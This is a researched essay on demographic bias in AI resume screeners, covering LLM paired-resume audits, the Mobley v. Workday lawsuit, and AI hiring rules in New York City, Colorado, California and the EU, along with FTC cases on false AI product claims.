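In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had tried to build software that would rate job applicants from one to five stars. Five unnamed people familiar with the project said that work had begun in 2014. The software learned from ten years of resumes sent to Amazon, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realized that the software did not treat men and women alike when it rated applicants for technical jobs. It marked down resumes that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and resumes from graduates of two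 women's colleges.

Engineers stopped the software from reacting to those terms, but they couldn't rule out that it would find other ways to tell men from women. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the software often recommended unqualified people.

Reuters gave no error rates, so outsiders don't know how heavily the software marked women down. They also don't know whether anyone missed out on a job because of it. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations but hadn't relied on them alone.

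The case is good evidence that software trained on a company's past applicants can learn to penalize women. It also shows that a company can find such a fault without help from outside critics. It is much weaker evidence about screeners built on today's language models, which learn from different data.

### Audits that disagreed

By 2024, researchers could study bias without a leak, because anyone could give a language model the same resume under different names. Their results were mixed. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) both describe them.

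Haozhe An and colleagues (2024) had models write emails announcing hiring decisions, and the models favored White applicants over Hispanic ones. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) tested models on about 361,000 resumes, and the models scored women higher and Black men lower. Wang and colleagues (2024) found a bias against men. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that models searching a pile of resumes for the best matches favored women's names in only 11.1% of cases. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that models favored some groups when choosing between candidates but penalized the same groups when setting salaries one person at a time.

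These results don't necessarily contradict one another. The studies used different models, resumes, names and questions, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. In Haozhe An's study, wording alone greatly changed acceptance rates across 820 versions of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic details about the employer could produce gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favoring Black and female candidates. Simple instructions not to discriminate didn't prevent these gaps.

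In 2025, a critic could cite a published audit for almost any claim about which group a language model puts at a disadvantage, and a vendor could cite another for the opposite claim.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tried to reduce the confusion by giving many models the same test. They based it on a field experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 of the largest US companies.

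Gao and colleagues invented four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers gave each model one candidate at a time, instructed it to act as a hiring manager, and had it answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

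The oldest model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023. It gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. Those pairs can't create a callback gap, because they add equally to both groups' totals. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, it accepted only the White-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times. The callback gap is the difference between those counts, divided by the number of pairs:

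(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether luck could explain such an uneven split. If names had no effect, each of the 1,396 split decisions would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 = 259,081 / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

The subtracted 1 is a small correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. Luck alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and above 10.83 about 0.1% of the time, so a value of 185.6 rules out luck for practical purposes.

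The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs share each advertisement. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly resampling whole advertisements, which put the gap between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

They compare that gap with a 1.6-point gap among the human recruiters in the field experiment, after adjusting for employer and occupation. Keita and colleagues put the experiment's overall gap at 2.1 points, nearly identical to GPT-3.5-turbo's.

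None of the 13 later models clearly favored White-coded names. The table shows the 12 models for which Gao and colleagues give an exact figure in the text.

| Model | White minus Black callback rate (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | Favored White-coded names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | No clear gap |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | No clear gap |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | Unclear after correction for 14 tests |
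| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | Unclear after correction for 14 tests |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | Favored Black-coded names |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | Favored Black-coded names |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | Favored Black-coded names |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | Favored Black-coded names |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | Favored Black-coded names |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | Favored Black-coded names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | Favored Black-coded names |

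The other two, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-oss-120b, had no clear gap either. Results for sex followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the other 12 models favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the training that developers use to shape a model's behavior may have shifted its preferences on race and sex together. They didn't test this explanation, and it fits Claude 3 Haiku poorly, because that model had the largest gap in favor of women but no clear racial gap. The panel has only one model from before 2024, GPT-3.5-turbo, so the results show that this model differed from its successors, but not that older models in general favored White applicants.

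A model with a small callback gap can also be very inconsistent within pairs. Llama-3.1-8B called back only one candidate in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that it chose the Black-named candidate in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White-named candidate in about 1,460. So the name may have changed the outcome for far more people than the gap suggests, in both directions. Some of those splits could be random, since these models don't always give the same answer twice, even at their most predictable setting.

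The setup was simpler than most real screening. The models received the employer, job title, location and date of each advertisement, but no job description, and had to answer in one word. An employer who supplies detailed requirements and asks for a score might get a different gap.

### How the question affects the answer

Vohra and Ravikiran studied that possibility directly. They started from Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid, in which models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. If the same thing happened in hiring, it could explain much of the disagreement between earlier audits.

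Researchers sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. Depending on the test, a model rated an applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in advance, across three fields, four group contrasts and three question formats. One or two of that many would normally look significant by chance, so they applied a statistical correction. None of the 36 was significant after the correction, and the reversal seen in charitable aid didn't appear. The shortlisting gap in hiring was only 0.2 percentage points, with the models accepting 56% of applicants.

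A result like this could also mean that the method wasn't sensitive enough. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings and tested whether their method recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The method was reliable only for disparities of 0.25 or more, and the disparities in dispute are smaller than that.

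They therefore collected more hiring data. With the extra rankings, they ruled out a penalty for Black-named applicants as large as the biggest ranking penalty in the charity study. They could not rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage. In ratings, Black-named applicants may have had a slight advantage, but it was not statistically significant after the correction.

The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. Applicants listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the same rankings. The difference could be due to chance, so the evidence doesn't quite support the paper's stronger conclusion that audit results reflect the audit's design *more* than demographic bias.

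In November 2026 Roy and colleagues reported the opposite order effect. Their four models picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer therefore can't correct for order with a general rule and would have to test its own model by reversing the list.

The same team found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. A separate test with US surnames also showed little or no bias. Individual scores still varied a lot. GPT-OSS-120B gave 55 out of 100 to a weakened resume under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 to the same resume under Pooja Duraisamy. But Roy and colleagues found such cases by searching the results afterward, and others went the opposite way, so the examples show unstable scoring rather than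 caste bias.

Current models have also become harder to test by comparing near-identical resumes. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, the models tied every set of applicants who differed only in a hobby or in the race their names suggested. When asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. An auditor who relied on this design would find no preference, but wouldn't learn how the same models rank applicants whose qualifications differ.

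To get around this, the two researchers mixed stronger and weaker profiles and balanced them across racial groups. That balance can easily fail, as it did in one of their own checks, where Black-named applicants had received weaker profiles in that part of the sample. Different wording seemed to shift ratings against Black-named applicants by 0.32 points, but the difference shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared the same profiles.

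### Pay, disability, age and dialect

Audits that measure only who gets an interview can miss bias in pay. Keita and colleagues, whose paper also appeared in November 2026, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 resumes, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. Average estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences between racial groups were much less consistent.

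The men's resumes also used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", so the models could have been reacting to the wording rather than the name. In a follow-up with 300 resumes and four models, Keita and colleagues changed the wording and the name separately. Stereotypically male wording raised the estimate in every case. A male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models in the recruiter's role, but for only one in the expert's role.

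The models were from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI had already retired GPT-3.5. The study is good evidence that wording and sex can affect a model's salary estimates, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in late-2026 models.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) also found that gender bias could differ between hiring and pay. Across the models they tested, women were about 14% more likely than men with the same resume to get a job offer, but most models suggested paying women less. The pay gap across all industries was under three cents on the dollar.

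The 2026 paper is based on a 2024 master's thesis and calls LLaMA 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 state of the art. A reader who saw only the year in a citation could easily assume the results describe current systems.

There is less evidence about disability, and it is also getting old. Glazko and colleagues (2024) added disability-related awards to otherwise identical resumes, and GPT-4 ranked the resumes with those awards lower. A version customized with instructions about inclusion showed less bias. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Training the models on human feedback made their racial bias less visible but did not remove their prejudice against the dialect.

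None of the language-model audits described here tested age. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates in each pair the same age, and Keita and colleagues kept age constant across all twelve versions. This is a serious gap, because a review of field experiments found that human employers discriminate against older and disabled applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. Age discrimination is also the claim that has gone furthest in the main court case about AI hiring.

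### When a finding of bias goes out of date

Findings of bias in hiring can go out of date, as the Gender Shades result for Microsoft did. Suppose a critic wrote in December 2026 that "AI screeners prefer White applicants, as tests of GPT-3.5 have shown." A vendor using GPT-5.4-mini could reply that its model showed no clear racial gap on the same test, and a vendor using GLM-5.1 could reply that its model showed a gap in the opposite direction.

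The critic would then be in the same position as those who cited Jia and Liang's 2017 results in 2020, except that the outdated claim would be about harm itself. The operator could reject that claim directly, without having to generalize from one subject to another.

The vendor's reply wouldn't show that its product is fair, though. Preferring Black-named applicants is also unequal treatment, as Gao and colleagues point out. A test of the underlying model also can't show how the finished product behaves under a particular employer's instructions. And if an employer used GPT-3.5 to reject applicants in 2023, the model's bias is still relevant evidence about those rejections, even though nobody can use the model today.

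A more durable version of the claim would name the model, the date, the output and the group:

In a 2026 test on 24,024 pairs of resumes, GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than equally qualified Black-named ones. Later models showed no such gap, and several favored Black-named candidates.

Several broader findings remain well supported. Details irrelevant to the job, such as the order in which candidates are listed, can change a model's choice. The direction of demographic bias varies between models and tasks, so a good result for one setup can't be assumed to hold for another. Human recruiters aren't neutral either. Keita and colleagues cite more than 140 field studies in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time.

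Having a person make the final decision doesn't fully solve the problem. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which a language model's biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

The evidence doesn't support a general claim that current models penalize Black applicants or that they are fair. It mostly concerns names, but applicants can reveal their background in other ways. It also comes from models that researchers could access, not the products large employers use.

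### Mobley v. Workday

The most important attempt to examine such a product is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring and personnel software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and being rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to a Reuters report cited in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230 Columbus, 2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications, while its customers decide whom to reject.

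In July 2024 the court dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. The court let Mobley continue on a theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group. It also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had supported Mobley at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

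The next major ruling, in May 2025, allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), applicants qualify if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and the result was not a recommendation to hire. Workday must also have passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

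Workday had argued that nobody could qualify, because its software "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict" whether applicants will succeed. The court contrasted this with the company's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and with Workday's description of its Candidate Skills Match feature. That feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court thought an applicant with a "low" score could count as someone Workday had denied a recommendation.

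Workday played down what its software did, while the people suing it argued that the software was influential. If the website was accurate, Workday's argument came close to underclaiming. Bowman had expected underclaiming from critics, but a vendor can also benefit from it when a more capable product would bring more responsibility.

At that stage Mobley needed only to plausibly allege that the applicants had enough in common. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, and Workday could still challenge the group after the two sides exchanged evidence.

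Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order of March 6, 2026 drew a lot of attention but changed little. A June ruling mattered more. Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, explain that the court let claims under California law proceed, even for applicants who lived and sought work outside California, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday had built and run the tools there. The court also allowed a claim that the software could infer illness from signs such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had raised it too late.

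On September 14 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that "there is no evidence" that its AI ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those people. It also says that each customer chooses whether to turn on the three disputed features, and that two different companies built them using different data. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings.

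These are Workday's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. It will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

### What each side would have to prove

To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disadvantage for a protected group. A long list of rejections isn't enough. According to figures the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness, people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of an offer, fewer than one person in 2,000 would get none after 100 applications. But chances vary enormously with the job and the applicant, so Mobley's record is a reason to investigate rather than proof of bias.

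The same figures weaken one of Workday's arguments. The company says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Since most applications fail anyway, both groups would reject many applicants even if the features were biased. A useful comparison would measure how often older and younger applicants advanced at each group of employers.

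That requires the plaintiffs to have applicants' ages and records showing which feature scored each application, what score it gave, what the employer saw and what happened next. Workday says the data exchanged in the case doesn't include ages, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age. It also says the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If this is accurate, the age claim has a serious weakness. The court suggested in 2025 that graduation years or work history could stand in for age.

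Access to the scores may be less of an obstacle. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in 2025 that Workday hosts the applicants' data, can see which customers have turned on AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up a person's Candidate Skills Match score. Applicants cannot find out any of this on their own. A lack of evidence that someone was scored could therefore mean either that the software never scored them or that nobody has produced the record yet.

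Even a clear gap in scores between older and younger applicants might come from differences in their skills or in the jobs they sought. A paired-resume test could help separate the effect of age from these other causes. An expert could take real applications, change only the graduation year or other signs of age, and run them through the version of the software in use at the time. If the change lowered the scores, that would be strong evidence that the software reacted to age. To connect that reaction to lost opportunities, the plaintiffs would still have to show that employers acted on the scores.

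Workday could use the same kind of test in its defense. The company would benefit from showing that scores stayed the same when only the signs of age changed, that older and younger applicants with similar skills got similar scores, or that recruiters ignored the scores. It could break up the group without proving that the software is fair, by showing that the features worked so differently from one employer to another that the applicants' claims don't belong together. The court has said that if the software only applied criteria an employer had chosen, Workday would be no more liable as an agent than the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer used to sort applicants by age.

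Calling Workday's software useless would do little for the plaintiffs. If its scores were random, older and younger applicants would get similar scores on average, and there would be no disparate impact to prove. Software can be both inaccurate and biased, as Amazon's apparently was, but the plaintiffs need to prove the bias and its effect on who advanced. How well the software picks good workers would matter more if they proved this and Workday then had to justify the gap between age groups.

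## Laws and enforcement, 2021 to 2026

The people suing Workday rely on discrimination laws that predate the software. Since 2021, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have added rules aimed at automated tools. Few of these rules depend on any claim about how capable the tools are. Most require a company to disclose a tool, count who gets through it, or let a person review its decisions.

| Rule | What someone must measure or report | Who does it | Position in December 2026 |
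|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | An auditor the employer hires | In force since July 2023 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The tool's role in a rejection, but not its bias | The employer | Starts January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| California privacy rules | Whether a hiring tool works and doesn't discriminate, if the employer wants an exemption | The employer | Start January 1, 2027 |
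| Connecticut, SB 5 | Whether AI played a part in layoffs | The employer | First duties began October 1, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, hiring tools | Accuracy, and possible bias in the data | The developer | Due in August 2026, but EU institutions backed a delay to December 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Accuracy and error rates of automated moderation | The platform | In force |

### New York City's audit law

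New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the law's three main duties for employers that screen candidates with an automated tool: they must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws would still apply. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks good workers. It needs only a count of who advanced, so a critic's opinion of the software's intelligence doesn't affect the result.

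The law is weakened by its limited scope. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its use.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have decided that theirs had too little influence for the law to apply, and some may have done an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

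Employers also have a financial reason to stay quiet. At $1,500 a day, one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and publishing a bad ratio on the company's website could help someone bring one. The safest course for many employers is to say that their software barely affects who gets hired. Workday made a similar argument in court.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, some of whom work for the ACLU, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, which US agencies generally treat as a sign of unequal impact. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because one audit contains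 many ratios.

Some of the audits revealed nothing about the tool. The law lets auditors use test data when there isn't enough real data, and some auditors filled in applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favor no group on average, so such an audit will usually make the tool look fair regardless of how it behaves.

Missing data was a much more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants didn't state their group. If all *x* might belong to this group, its true selection rate lies in this range:

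*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

For example, suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and half of the men, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.6 if the tool rejected them all (a selection rate of 45/150, or 30%) and about 1.27 if it selected them all. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues think it unlikely that all the missing applicants belong to one group. When they assumed that those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, that share fell to 28%.

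The city did little to catch bad audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible for enforcement, had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the agency. The agency hadn't consulted the city's own technology office, which could have helped it interpret the audits.

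The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It now has more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. WilmerHale is a law firm that defends companies in such investigations, so it has an interest in stressing the risk, but the agency's resources have grown.

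### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's first law was much more ambitious. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of traits such as age. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent it. Users also had to carry out annual reviews and offer appeals, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

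The AI law that Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024 never took effect. It was due to start on February 1, 2026, but lawmakers moved the date to June 30, and in May 2026 they replaced the whole law. The new one drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains.

Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer must tell applicants if software will materially influence its decision, and must describe the software's role within 30 days of a rejection. Applicants can then ask for a person to reconsider, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law doesn't require anyone to test for bias, and it excludes content moderation.

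The law lets a rejected applicant ask for the tool's name, developer and version number, and requires employers to keep the relevant records for three years. These records could help settle disputes like the one in the Workday case, where the two sides are still arguing over whose applications the software scored. A critic could also use the version number to check whether a published audit tested the software that an employer used.

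Colorado's law covers more software than New York's, because the output only has to be more than a trivial factor in the decision and affect the result. But it exempts software that only summarizes or organizes applications for a human reader, so vendors still benefit from describing their products modestly.

Enforcement will be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take 40% of one full-time job.

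Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 law in April 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces an order, which both sides wanted, that stops the attorney general from even opening an investigation under that law or its replacement. The order protects companies for anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's upcoming request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days to file that request once Colorado adopts its final rules. The court had not ruled by mid-November, so employers' duties will probably begin on January 1 with nobody able to enforce them.

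### California and Connecticut

California's privacy regulations, which start on the same day, cover a tool only if it makes a significant decision without real human involvement. A business must then let people opt out of the tool or appeal to a person. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes an exception for hiring. An employer can skip this duty if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tool "works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating".

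An employer's exemption under this law depends on a claim about capability, that the tool can judge ability, and a claim about harm, that it doesn't discriminate. Both must be true, so a critic could defeat the exemption by disproving either. A critic who argued carelessly that the tool can't judge ability could lose that point and still win by showing discrimination, provided the evidence of discrimination was separate.

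Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 1 employers announcing mass layoffs have had to disclose whether AI was involved. That duty concerns jobs that AI replaces, and a company can comply without knowing its software's error rates.

### European rules on hiring and moderation

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, state how accurate the system is and by what measure, and design it so that people can oversee it. For hiring tools, developers mostly assess their own compliance. The Act exempts some systems from the high-risk category if they do only minor preparatory work, but not if they profile individuals, a restriction that New York's law lacks.

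These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, largely because the technical standards weren't ready and businesses wanted simpler rules. The European Parliament and the member states backed December 2, 2027 as the new date for hiring tools.

One part of the EU's AI Act rests partly on a claim that a technology works badly. Since February 2025, the Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such software, noting that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. That argument would weaken if emotion recognition became reliable. But the preamble also says that employers have power over workers and that the software is intrusive, and both objections would still apply if the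 software were accurate.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, is the main law on moderation. Platforms must tell users why they removed a post and whether software made the decision, and they can't leave appeals entirely to software. They must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms have to break these figures down by official EU language, which should expose some of the tools' weakness in languages other than English.

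The breakdown doesn't cover dialects or groups of users, so it would miss the kind of gap that Sap and colleagues found. Platforms also have some freedom in how they calculate error. For instance, a platform could report the share of automated removals that it later reversed, which would leave out everyone who never appealed.

The Act also gives approved researchers a right to some of the platforms' data, which could eventually make outsiders less dependent on public services and open models. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern biased moderation.

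### Cases where failure is the legal claim

In the United States, the FTC can act against a company for claiming too much about its product. Under the FTC's ban on deceptive practices, an objective claim about a product implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. The FTC can therefore win by proving either that the claim is false or that the seller lacked adequate evidence when making it. In the second case, the FTC doesn't have to show that the product fails.

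In April 2025, the FTC announced a case against Workado, which sold software that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised the software as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose writing, and that the underlying model had been designed for academic text. Because the FTC could compare the advertised accuracy of a specific product with its measured accuracy on a specific kind of text, it didn't need to claim that software can never detect AI writing.

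In December 2024, the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision, which had said its face recognition software had no racial or gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for this claim, so the agency didn't have to measure the bias itself. It also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised.

How much proof the FTC needs depends on what the company promised. In November 2024, the agency accused Evolv, which makes AI security scanners, of exaggerating how well they detect weapons and ignore harmless items. At one school, a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. One missed knife is enough to disprove a promise to catch every weapon, but showing that the scanners are worse than metal detectors would require comparing the two.

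The FTC can also challenge a practice as unfair, whatever the company advertised. It must show that the practice causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. In 2023 it used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters. The FTC said false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods, and Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for security. Because benefits count in this test, a company can respond to an exaggerated claim that its system is useless by presenting the system's successes.

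All four companies settled, so no court weighed the FTC's evidence at trial. The cases do show that regulators can take seriously the charge that a specific product does not work as promised. The Workado case came after Donald Trump returned to office, so action against false claims about AI continued after the change of government. State laws on AI discrimination have faced much greater difficulties.

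### The federal case against state rules

In a December 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump criticized Colorado's first law by name, arguing that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and federal agencies to consider withholding some grants. It also directs the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" conflict with the ban on deception. The order doesn't cancel any state law by itself.

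The reasoning assumes that a model's output is true until someone corrects it for bias. That assumption is often wrong for a resume screener. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes accepted only one of two equally qualified candidates, and correcting it to treat them alike would not make a true output false.

The argument is stronger for real applicants, whose qualifications may differ between groups. If an employer adjusted its scores until every group advanced at the same rate, it might pass over stronger candidates. But the 2024 law covered only "unlawful" differences, a word the order leaves out when it quotes the definition. Under federal employment law, an employer can defend a test that has unequal effects by showing that the test is job-related and necessary for the business.

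The Justice Department (2026) joined xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's law in April and added a constitutional argument. It objects that the law made companies prevent unintended disparities but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. It also argues that companies afraid of being sued would adjust their systems by race and sex even if no court had found anything unlawful. That concern has some basis, since several recent models favor Black-named candidates in paired tests. But the law never took effect, so it can't have been directly enforced against the makers of those models.

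### The reasons lawmakers and companies gave

The published objections to these laws do not cite underclaiming, though one might expect them to if it had weakened the laws. A governor could have written, for example, that researchers had wrongly called these systems useless, so their warnings about bias deserved less weight.

Polis signed the 2024 bill "with reservations" and warned of a "complex compliance regime", according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. The governor also worried about innovation and preferred a national approach. JD Supra's *Colorado's First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* notes that Polis asked lawmakers to "reexamine" the idea of algorithmic discrimination. That request comes closest to challenging the critics, but Polis was objecting on legal grounds to holding companies responsible for results and was not complaining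 about bad research.

Veto messages from two other states are similar. In March 2025 Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill much like Colorado's, saying that it would burden small firms and slow innovation, and that existing laws already banned discrimination. That October California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill limiting automated management and hiring decisions, partly because it would have covered harmless tools.

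Companies mostly talked about cost and scope. The Consumer Technology Association was among the groups that urged Colorado Governor Jared Polis to veto the state's 2024 AI bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Trade groups said in a joint letter, posted by the lenders' association AFSA (2024), that AI policy needed a national discussion. The software industry group BSA sent the legislature its own edited version of the law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* attributes the law's 2026 replacement to years of negotiation, in which technology companies warned that the old law would drive business out of the state.

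The lobbying continued after Colorado gave in. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said that companies needed at least 12 months to prepare. The state had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that the promise wasn't binding. Crenshaw also complained that Colorado hadn't estimated what its rules would cost.

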